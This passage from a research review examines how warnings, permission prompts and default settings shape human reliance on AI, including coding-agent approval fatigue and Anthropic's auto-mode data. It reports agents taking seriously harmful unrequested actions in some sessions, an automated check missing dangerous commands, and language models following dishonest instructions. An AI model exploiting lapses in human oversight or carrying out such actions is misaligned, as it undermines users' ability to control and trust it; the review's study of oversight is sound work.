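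People who saw the model as having more of a mind did not trust it more. Trust in its output was highest after the tool video (4.77 out of 7) and lowest after the companion video (4.31). A warning against treating chatbots as people might therefore not reduce trust in the facts they give, and presenting them as useful tools could increase that trust.

The second study, in August 2025, measured reliance, defined as giving the same answer as a fictitious model called Theta. Its 604 participants answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. They saw an answer and an explanation attributed to Theta. Half of the answers were wrong and, independently, half of the explanations were self-contradictory.

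| Video | Agreed with Theta |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

The descriptions had no detectable overall effect on reliance, although the companion video again changed beliefs about the model's mental capacities. Participants could not tell Theta's mistakes from its correct answers. They agreed with 80% of its wrong answers and 71% of its right ones, which implies that they answered about 45% of the questions correctly, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

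Participants did notice contradictions. Agreement was 85% when the explanation was consistent and 62% when it contradicted itself. The drop was larger after the machine video, from 87% to 57%, and Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of a model as a machine may keep people alert. Any extra alertness did not help in this experiment, because half of the self-contradictory explanations accompanied a correct answer. Rejecting one was therefore as likely to be a mistake as an improvement. Alertness would help only where contradictions are a sign of error, as they probably are in ordinary use.

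### Why a constant warning may fail

A notice that appears under every answer appears under the right ones and the wrong ones alike. For a user who knows this, seeing the notice leaves the chance of an error where it was:

*P*(wrong | notice shown) = *P*(wrong)

A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes can make users who thought it never erred less ready to accept its answers. But it can't help them tell wrong answers from right ones unless it leads them to check, and checking every answer may not be worth their time.

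Suppose a chatbot gets 5 answers in 100 wrong, each error that slips through costs the user £1, and a check takes 10p worth of her time and always finds the error. Checking an answer then saves 5p on average but costs 10p, so a user who believes the notice and still checks nothing is making a reasonable choice. If the chatbot instead marked 10 of the 100 answers as doubtful, and 3 of the 5 errors were among them, checking a marked answer would save 30p on average and be well worth doing. She would probably miss the other two errors, because checking one of the 90 unmarked answers would save only about 2p.

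One of this argument's two testable parts is that users need to know *which* answers are doubtful, and there is some evidence for it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up to the team's first trial. Seventy-two AI-trained doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw a general figure for ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light, based on the average judgement of three other language models. That group's reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than those of doctors who saw the recommendations alone (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

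Every doctor in the treatment group saw both the traffic light and the benchmark figure, so the benefit can't be credited to the traffic light alone. The benchmark figure may have contributed, although earlier experiments with a single stated reliability give little reason to expect a large effect. Other models may also have spotted the planted errors more easily than they would natural ones. Models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement would be misleading, as it was when two Patriot batteries reported the same false missile.

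A cue also has to correctly identify where the errors are. Bo and colleagues tested highlighting based on the model's own uncertainty. It marked particular words, which a disclaimer cannot do, but it affected reliance less than either of their other interventions. Describing the kinds of task on which a system tends to fail looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which such descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on a system appropriately in three fields.

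The other part of the argument is that users need to know *how* to check. "Check important info" doesn't tell them how, much like the instruction to Skitka's student pilots that they must verify the aid's directives, which made no detectable difference. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that adding sources to a model's answers increased reliance on the correct ones and reduced it on the incorrect ones. Blanchard and colleagues report that explanations without sources increased reliance on both. They suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. That fits the results, but the experiment added the sources to the answers, not to a warning. None of these studies compared a warning alone with the same warning plus a source.

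Another plausible explanation is that people stop noticing a notice they have seen many times, but this research offers hardly any direct support for it. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people rated short passages of advice on finance, medicine and AI that had no disclaimer, a small or bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. The disclaimer's position made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. Todkar takes the low rating for banners on AI passages, 3.11 out of 5, as a sign that users had learned to ignore them. But people gave almost the same rating, 3.12, when there was no disclaimer, so the question can hardly have measured a disclaimer's influence.

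The survey also asked people about only ten or so passages in one sitting, and the trials of warnings were similarly brief. To measure habituation, an experimenter would have to follow the same users for weeks, plant some errors early and others late, and record how often the users check. Coding agents that repeatedly ask for approval offer a better chance to study habituation, because every request leaves a record of what the user did.

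## Permission prompts and default settings in coding agents

A coding agent writes and repairs software by reading files, editing them and running commands on its user's computer. Many ask for permission before some of these actions. A regular user may answer dozens of these requests a day, and the repetition may lead people to stop reading them.

### What a prompt asks of the user

Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, long had default settings that let it read files freely but do little else. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), it needed the user's explicit approval for higher-impact actions such as editing a file or running a command. The permission prompt shows the proposed action and waits for an answer. To answer well, the user has to work out what the action would do, whether it is part of the task she set, and whether she could undo it.

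The type of action triggers this kind of prompt, whether or not anything looks wrong. If the prompt were an alarm, nearly every alert would be false. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous, that reading a request closely takes ten seconds, and that a developer who reads closely recognises the danger half the time. Reading all 1,000 takes her 2.8 hours. By the checking rule, this is worthwhile only if a dangerous action would set her back more than about 5.6 hours of work. Losing a customer database would set her back far more than that and losing a scratch file far less, so it makes sense to read some requests closely and approve others at a glance.

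Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully in general, while 20.6% said they approved by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

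Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review, and 64% answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type. This figure is less worrying than it sounds, because it includes people who skim only the safest type of request. The 21% who often approved requests to read passwords or other sensitive files without close review are a greater concern.

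Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Among them, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Careful code review does not make up for lax approvals, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the finished code.

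Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The association remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how long and how often people had used agents. Hearing about incidents probably didn't make anyone careless. Perhaps developers who give agents more freedom also see more go wrong. Still, the result gives little reason to expect a general warning about agents to make people read permission prompts.

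Both surveys recruited volunteers and relied on their descriptions of their own habits. People may not remember how closely they read a prompt, and they may not want to admit that they didn't read it closely.

### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how people answer permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one ordinary permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful could run, whatever the tester answered.

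Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the automated check it was about to offer in place of most prompts, and the check blocked 937 of them (89%). The other figures in the table follow from the published counts.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
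|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little even as a second check. They rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

It is less clear how well these results apply to developers at work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted, while refusing a request might have delayed a task they were paid to finish. When Marcoccia and colleagues put money at stake, people accepted wrong advice from an AI less often. A developer also knows things about her own project that a tester can't, such as which folder holds the only copy of a file.

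Other features of the study may have made testers more careful than ordinary users. People tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and the testers answered only 50 prompts, while a regular user may have answered thousands. The true rate among developers could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

The fall from 17% to 5% suggests that repetition makes people reject fewer dangerous commands, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who worked fastest and read least from the start.

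Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers rejected harmless requests. Without that rate, we can't tell whether testers became less vigilant (a drop in sensitivity) or more willing to approve (a shift in response bias). Suppose they rejected 3% of harmless requests early on. If they still rejected 3% after 50 prompts, their sensitivity, *d′*, fell from 0.93 to 0.24, and they could barely tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. If they rejected only 0.5% after 50 prompts, their *d′* stayed at 0.93, and they had only become more willing to approve any request.

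People may approve a dangerous command because they can no longer tell it apart from safe ones, or because they notice something odd and approve it anyway. Fewer prompts or a clearer display may help with the first problem. In the second case, people need a stronger reason to refuse, which developers may already have because their own work is at risk.

The automated check's score of 89% is incomplete for the same reason. Blocking every command would have scored 100%, so the check's usefulness also depends on how many harmless commands it would have blocked in the same sessions. At Gusto, a company that uses the check, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, but Anthropic does not report how many of those blocks were justified.

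Anthropic published the study to justify a change to its product and chose which comparisons to publish. The software developer Simon Willison agrees, in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe. But he points out that the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and wants more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims.

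### Evidence from other comparisons

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automated check in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

These sessions involved real projects, but users were not randomly assigned to the two modes. At that time, users or their employers had to opt in to the automated check, and those who did may have been more experienced or doing different work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If they flagged more harmless sessions from users of the automated check, the share of flagged sessions that were harmful would be lower for that mode even if the check prevented no harm.

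A better comparison would randomly assign people to a method of approval and include requests that they should approve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment in which 80 volunteers used four kinds of display to make 960 decisions about unsafe and legitimate requests. Yan took a similar approach to comparing methods of control in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned tasks.

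Salerno and colleagues compared three ways for users to control an agent's actions. One group approved or refused every action. For another, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven overreaching ones. A third group set four standing rules in advance, each of which could allow a type of action, block it, or ask the user when it came up. The researchers report that the rules blocked fewer of the overreaching actions than either other method. People set most of the rules to "ask" and then approved most of the overreaching actions when prompted.

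Some of those approvals may have been reasonable. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* treats what the task authorises and what the user would prefer as separate standards that can conflict. Someone who asks an agent to rename a file may also be happy for it to tidy the folder. An experimenter who counts every such approval as inattention will overstate how inattentive people are.

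### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for the user's approval before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, and suggests that many people click through prompts reflexively but give plans more scrutiny. In March 2026, Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate for prompts. If it calculated both rates the same way, the share of prompts that users refused fell from 7% to 3% in about five months.

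However, the rates do not show how many prompts or plans deserved rejection. A user who read every prompt closely would still approve 97% of them if 97% were acceptable. The refusal rate could also have fallen because the agent got better at choosing commands.

A plan contains more decisions than a single command, so it gives the user more to object to. Suppose each decision in a plan has a 3% chance of being unacceptable, independently of the others. The chance that a plan with 16 decisions contains at least one unacceptable decision is

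1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

Users who examined prompts and plans with equal care could therefore produce the gap that Anthropic reports. The figure of 16 decisions is only an assumption, but it shows that a large gap can arise without a large difference in attention.

Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for changes before work starts, whereas refusing a command interrupts work in progress. A user who has approved a plan has already agreed in principle to many of the commands needed to carry it out.

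Attention probably still explains part of the gap. The testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, so a high approval rate is not evidence that people read the prompts. Users' settings also suggest that many find the prompts tiresome. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run some commands without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

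People who have turned off their prompts contribute few answers to the 97% approval rate, so it disproportionately reflects people who still see prompts, including new users and those cautious enough to keep them. If these users are more careful than the others, their 3% refusal rate may overstate how often the others would refuse.

Independent records suggest that many users examine what the agent produces. *SWE-chat* (2026) analysed coding sessions from real users, who pushed back on Claude Code's response after about 46% of their instructions. A developer may approve 30 commands while barely reading them and then object to the result. Objecting afterwards works well for a badly written function, which the agent can rewrite, but not for a deleted file with no backup.

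To find out whether people review actions at all before approving them, an employer could measure more than the approval rate. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, and testing them with planted errors that the system intercepts before they can do harm. Review time is especially informative because nobody can read a long command in half a second. If approval is only a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than its settings indicate.

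### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Users who no longer approve each action may still watch what the agent is doing. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with about 750 sessions.

Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic interprets the rise as a change of strategy, in which new users approve each action and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

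Experienced users' higher rate of interruptions per turn doesn't necessarily mean they monitor the agent more closely, even though one might expect complacent users to interrupt less. If users are equally likely to interrupt each minute of work, longer turns will contain more interruptions. Turns about 1.8 times as long would be enough to raise the rate from 5% to 9%. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, which would need more human input.

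The comparison is also between newer and more experienced users, not necessarily the same people over time. Those who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, and they may have been more willing to trust it from the start. Claude Code at the time required everyone to begin with manual approval, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people discovering a setting they would have chosen on the first day.

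Users' reasons for interrupting agents suggest that they mostly monitor the direction of the work. They can do this attentively and still miss a dangerous command. In Anthropic's analysis, users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or correct the agent (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

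Wu and colleagues also found no sign that developers made up for giving agents more autonomy by being more careful elsewhere. Developers who gave more autonomy tended to closely review fewer of the requests they still received, and they did not report using more safeguards. This is evidence against a deliberate change of strategy, although the survey did not measure how well people monitored an agent as it worked.

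Monitoring is also harder than approving, because the user gets no prompt to check. Skitka's student pilots missed events that their aid did not announce, even after training. Users may also interrupt too late. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions taken through its public programming interface were irreversible, so a late interruption would usually mean lost time rather than permanent damage. But its model made those estimates from limited context, and a single irreversible action can do serious harm.

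People should check an agent less as it becomes more reliable, so less intervention is not necessarily a mistake. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate doubled on the hardest tasks Anthropic's staff gave it, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Researchers cannot tell good calibration from complacency by the overall interruption rate. They would need to know whether users interrupt the agent when it is making a serious mistake and let it continue otherwise.

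### A new default

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced an automated check for Claude Code that reviews the agent's actions in the user's place and blocks those it classifies as too risky. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described the existing settings, which required the user's approval for every file change and command, as "purposefully conservative" and "a safe default". At first, users had to select the automated check. On 14 August, it became the default for new sessions on several individual and team plans, as Hall reported in *PSA* (2026).

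On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the same default to most of its Claude apps on these plans the following week. It had collected its evidence on Claude Code, where users can test and inspect much of the agent's work. People who use the apps for other tasks may find mistakes harder to recognise.

A default setting signals to users what needs their attention, even if they never read the company's explanation. The old default implied that every change and command deserved their decision, while the new one implies that most do not and that software can pick out the exceptions. A user may keep the new default because she trusts the automated check or because she never opens the settings menu, but either way she relies more on the agent.

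The effect also depends on what users did before. Someone who read every prompt now has fewer chances to stop a mistake, while someone who had bypassed all permission checks gains a safeguard if she switches to the new mode. Users who had chosen a different default could keep it, although some saw a one-time prompt asking whether they wanted to switch. The change therefore most directly affected people who had never chosen a setting, many of whom were probably new to the tool.

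Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that serve real customers. The new default makes this advice harder to follow, because users have to remember it without a routine prompt and notice when such a change is about to happen. The advice could work like the general warnings given to chatbot users, which mention a risk without indicating when it is present.

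A default could instead keep prompts for those changes. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted agents to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts state whether an action can be undone, and that irreversible actions require extra confirmation. They also caution against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since people may click "allow" because they are tired or in a hurry. A system that learned from such clicks could stop asking about actions that the user had approved without reading the prompt.

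Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, reports that about 7% of chats using its automated review lead to any interruption. If a larger share of the remaining prompts concern real risks, users have more reason to read them. But a user who has not followed the agent's work for an hour may find it harder to judge whether its next action makes sense.

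Anthropic could test the new default by randomly assigning it to some new users and the old one to others. It would need to count the harmful actions in all sessions, not only flagged ones, and the harmless actions that users or the automated check blocked. It could also plant a few harmless but clearly mistaken actions during the first week and again after several months to see whether people under either default had stopped checking what the agent does.

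## How language-model agents differ from earlier automation

A cockpit aid gives the same alerts whatever its pilot has heard about it. An experimenter can therefore brief two groups of pilots differently, give them the same aid, and attribute any difference in errors to the briefing's effect on the pilots. This reasoning can fail with a language-model agent, because the instructions given to the operator may also end up in the agent's prompt and change its output. The agent's phrasing can also make its answers seem more or less dependable, and its accuracy varies with what people ask it to do.

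### Instructions that reach the machine

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested how the way people instruct a machine affects what they ask it to do, using 13 studies with more than 8,000 people. In the main task, participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls, so they could profit by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others delegated the reporting to a program. Those who delegated could write a rule for each possible roll, choose examples for the program to learn from, or set a goal on a scale from accuracy to profit.

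About 95% of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves, compared with about 75% of those who wrote rules for a program and fewer than one in six of those who set it a goal. Those who chose training examples fell in between. Someone who writes rules has to spell out the lie, for example by telling the program to report a six whenever the die shows a one, while someone who asks for maximum profit can get the same result without stating the lie.

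In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and either language models or paid human agents carried them out. The models were far more likely than the human agents to follow fully dishonest instructions. Adding a prohibition to the prompt reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it, and the most effective prohibition explicitly forbade cheating on the task at hand. These experiments concern dishonesty rather than reliance, and newer models may refuse more often. Still, they show that the method of instruction changed what people asked for, and that a prohibition in the prompt separately changed what the models did.

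A caution in the prompt can also reduce how often a model makes things up. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (*Communications Medicine*, 2025) gave six language models 300 short clinical cases, each containing one invented detail, such as a disease that does not exist. On average, the models accepted or elaborated on the invented detail in 66% of their responses. A brief instruction to use only clinically validated information and acknowledge uncertainty lowered that to 44%. For GPT-4o, the rate fell from 53% to 23%.

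Because every case contained an invented detail, the study can't show whether the caution made the models better at telling real details from invented ones or just more likely to question anything unusual. A model that questions a real but rare disease may also mislead a doctor. The fall in fabrication does show that warning the models can improve the final decision without changing the person who makes it.

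Suppose a hospital warns its doctors that AI tools invent details, and some doctors paste the warning into their prompts. Without the warning in its prompt, the model gets 20 answers in 100 wrong. Doctors follow three of the ten obvious errors and nine of the ten subtle ones. With the warning, the model stops making the obvious errors but still makes the subtle ones. The doctors behave as before, so they still follow nine of those ten.

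| | No caution in the prompt | Caution in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors that doctors follow | 3 of 10 | none made |
| Subtle errors that doctors follow | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All errors that doctors follow | 12 of 20 | 9 of 10 |
| Share of wrong answers followed | 60% | 90% |

The warning changed only which errors reached the doctors. The hospital would see fewer mistakes and might wrongly credit its doctors with being more careful. An experimenter who reported only the share of wrong answers that doctors followed would wrongly conclude that the warning had made doctors more gullible.

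An experimenter can avoid this problem by fixing the agent's output in advance. In *Is That Clear?*, for example, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) assembled every answer from paragraphs they had prepared and checked. This isolates the effect on people but leaves out any effect the same words would have on a working agent. To measure both, an experimenter could use four groups, giving the caution to the operator, the agent, both or neither, and record the agent's errors and the operator's response to them. A hospital deciding whether to issue the caution needs to know the combined effect, but explaining why it works requires measuring the two effects separately.

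Some instructions, such as a poster on the office wall, reach only the operator. The standing instructions that a deployer writes for its product usually reach only the model, so a company can change an agent's accuracy overnight without its users reading anything new.

### How a model's wording affects its users

Older aids showed a confidence level only if a designer added a gauge or a percentage. A language model's answer always has a tone, which can suggest how far to believe it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less often and were more accurate. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

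*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports an experiment in which people could look elsewhere for answers. Those who searched the web agreed with the AI less blindly and answered more accurately, but overall accuracy was still lower with the AI than without it. Expressions of doubt can therefore reduce the harm from a model's errors without making the model worth consulting.

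A hedge helps most if it appears mainly on wrong answers. If a model hedges on nearly everything, users learn no more from its hedges than from a permanent disclaimer. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) searched real chatbot conversations for language expressing uncertainty and found it in 62% of responses from Grok, xAI's chatbot. They counted phrases and did not test whether the hedged answers were wrong more often.

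Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 exchanges that users had shared publicly or agreed to release. When an answer made a checkable claim and the user replied, the user asked for support or disputed the answer 28.7% of the time. The ratio of users who asked for support to users who simply carried on was about 10% higher after hedged answers than after unhedged ones. The difference in outright disputes was even smaller.

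This is much weaker causal evidence than Kim and colleagues' experiment. Models may hedge more on difficult questions, where users would question the answer anyway. The conversation also doesn't show whether a user opened another tab to check an answer. The topic, the type of request and how far the conversation had progressed predicted users' replies better than the answer's wording did, though neither these features nor the wording predicted them well.

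Models can also make an answer sound well supported without giving a source the reader can check. Biswas and Lin detected appeals to research, experts, reports or another authority in 31.9% of answers, but a web address in only 1.33%. After allowing for false matches in their search, they put the ratio of answers with such appeals to answers with a web address at roughly 16 to 1. Some of the gap exists because the released conversations do not preserve every source that users saw on screen.

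### Warmth

Yazan and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's friendly manner affects how people use its answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot answer generated beforehand. Three of the six answers were right. For half of the participants, they had the chatbot rewrite the same answers with emojis and emotional language, opening with "Amazing question!" and closing with an offer to explore the topic further. Everyone could question the chatbot, search the web or use another AI, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited.

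When the chatbot was warm, the odds that people agreed with wrong answers roughly doubled, so a person who would otherwise have agreed half the time would have agreed about two-thirds of the time. The estimated effect for right answers was almost as large but narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Warmth may therefore have made people readier to agree with any answer, a shift in response bias, rather than worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

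The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers' model adjusted for participants' confidence and for how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot, both of which they rated after answering. A warm manner might work by making a question seem easy for the chatbot, in which case adjusting for that perception would hide part of the effect. A direct comparison also found no significant difference between the two styles in how often people answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong.

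The chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked its answers. Checking depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more visited those sites less, but they rated their trust after the task, so some may have reported low trust because their checks had just exposed the chatbot's mistakes.

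Visiting ordinary websites did not predict better answers either, whereas consulting another AI did. This result is weak evidence about the value of web search in general, because Yazan and colleagues chose questions with confusing search results and used the most common misleading result as the chatbot's wrong answer. A participant who searched carefully could easily find results that seemed to confirm the mistake.

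### Clarifying questions

An assistant that asks about a user's needs before answering can usually give a better answer, but the questions may also make the user think it has understood everything else. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 180 people who used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as buying a car or finding a flat. Half received an answer straight away, and half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person saw three answers, two of which each broke a requirement in the brief.

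The last two rows of the table follow from the group averages.

| | No questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted sound answers unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted flawed answers unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Response bias (*c*) | 0.00 | −0.38 |

People who had answered questions were more willing to accept answers, whether sound or flawed, but were about as good as the others at telling the two apart. They were also more satisfied with the assistant, although their general trust in it did not differ detectably.

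Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. The prepared answers followed the preferences of people who had stated them, while the experimenters chose those details at random for everyone else. Someone who hadn't stated any preferences might therefore reject a sound answer because it recommended the wrong kind of car for her. The better match doesn't excuse accepting an answer that breaks a stated requirement, but it means the questions themselves may not have caused the whole difference.

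People had more trouble catching errors in the parts of the answer that the assistant's questions had covered. In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock within a week, and the assistant asked whether she wanted to install it herself. The flawed answer respected her choice but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. People accepted 60% of answers with this kind of error and named the error in 23% of cases. When the error was in a part that no question had covered, they accepted 43% and named the error in 37% of cases. People may assume that an answer has already been checked if it repeats the user's preference.

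After the experimenters revealed the errors, participants recalled whether they had noticed them. They had accepted the faulty paragraph in 24% of the cases where they said they had noticed the error, 90% where they had suspected a problem without identifying it, and 92% where they had noticed nothing. These are recollections, but they fit the evidence from chatbot warnings that doubt does little to stop people from accepting errors unless it leads them to the error itself.

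### Reliability that changes with the request

Conventional aids could have a stated reliability, however incomplete, because they did one job. A language-model agent may correct a paragraph, plan a trip and repair a program in the same afternoon. Suppose it is right on 95% of routine requests and 60% of difficult ones. If a share *p* of requests is routine, its overall accuracy is

0.95*p* + 0.60(1 − *p*)

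| Routine requests | Difficult requests | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 77.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 67% |

The agent is the same in every row. One colleague could truthfully report that it is right 88% of the time and another that it is right 67% of the time, but neither figure would match its accuracy on any request that either of them makes.

An agent's average accuracy is also a poor guide to when to check its answers. Suppose a check takes 10p worth of time and catches half of all errors, and each uncaught error costs £2. A check then saves an average of 5p on a routine request and 40p on a difficult one, so the user should check only the difficult ones. If she knows only that the agent is 88% accurate overall, she expects each check to save 12p, so she checks everything. Over 100 requests, this saves her £2 after the cost of checking. Checking only the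 20 difficult requests would have saved her £6.

An agent's overall accuracy can fall after an update that improves it, because users may respond by giving it harder work. If the update raises accuracy to 97% on routine requests and 70% on difficult ones, and the mix shifts to 30% routine and 70% difficult, overall accuracy would be about 78%. That is ten points lower than before the update, although the agent improved at both kinds of task. A company tracking how often users correct the agent would have to compare routine and difficult requests separately to see the improvement.

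Any stated figure also goes out of date. Yazan and colleagues had planned to reuse questions that earlier language models had answered badly, but newer models could answer most of them, so they had to write five of their six questions themselves. The correct answer to one, about the country with the most forest per person, changed after the experiment ended, and a model that kept giving the old answer would have become wrong.

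### Expectations that carry over between tasks

People may not form separate expectations of an AI's accuracy for each kind of task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated AI for three tasks in random order. The AI was right on 30% of grammar checks, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. Each task had ten trials. In each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

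Participants' opinions of the AI's accuracy partly carried over from one task to the next. Those who rated its accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Since people delegated more when they believed the AI was accurate, good experiences with pictures could lead them to delegate grammar checks to a system that usually got them wrong.

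A model that is poor at one task may well be poor at another, so Biswas and colleagues set too strict a standard when they treat a complete reset between tasks as rational. How much a user should infer from one task about another depends on how closely the model's accuracy on the two is related, and participants could not learn that from only three tasks. They may have made a sensible guess that misled them in this experiment.

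Participants also changed their minds slowly within each task. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to their initial opinion, then used Bayes' theorem to calculate how far each result should have moved it. If someone starts with an estimate of 60% and gives it as much weight as ten observed results, one correct answer should raise the estimate by 40/11, or about 3.6 percentage points. On average, participants moved their estimates about half as far as the theorem implied, which would be 1.9 points in this example.

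The true shortfall may be smaller. The researchers estimated the weight of each person's initial opinion by asking how it would change after one right or one wrong answer. People answer such questions imprecisely, and errors in a predictor like this usually make the measured relationship look weaker than it is. But even users who learned at the ideal rate would struggle with a real agent, because it may change before they have seen enough results on any one task.

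### What counts as relying on an agent

Reliance on an alarm can be measured by whether the operator acts on it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, identify three reasons why this kind of measure fits language models poorly. A user may shape an answer over many turns, so there is no single moment of acceptance. The answer may be partly right, and the user may keep one paragraph and reject the next. Some requests, such as those for career advice, have no agreed standard for a correct answer.

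Proposed measures of reliance include how much of a model's text survives in the user's final version and how the model's suggestions influence the user over the course of a conversation. Surviving text is ambiguous, because a user may leave a paragraph unedited after checking it line by line and finding it correct, or without reading it at all. An experimenter would also need to record what the user opened and include some planted errors, as in the older experiments.

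Ibrahim and colleagues also propose judging reliance by its outcome, so that someone who relies on a model and fails to reach her goal would count as having overrelied. This allows researchers to study advice that has no single right answer, but it confuses poor judgement with bad luck. A user who follows an agent on routine tasks it gets right 95% of the time will still have a bad outcome in one case out of 20. Calling these cases overreliance would suggest that she should have checked, even where checking wasn't worth the effort. Outcomes over many similar decisions are a fairer test of her policy.

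### Language models that rely on other tools

An agent often acts on the output of another program, much as a pilot acts on an automated aid. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how false information from such a program affects language models that look for security flaws in code. They used pairs of real functions, one with a vulnerability and one in which developers had fixed it. The model received each function with notes from a static analyser, which inspects code without running it.

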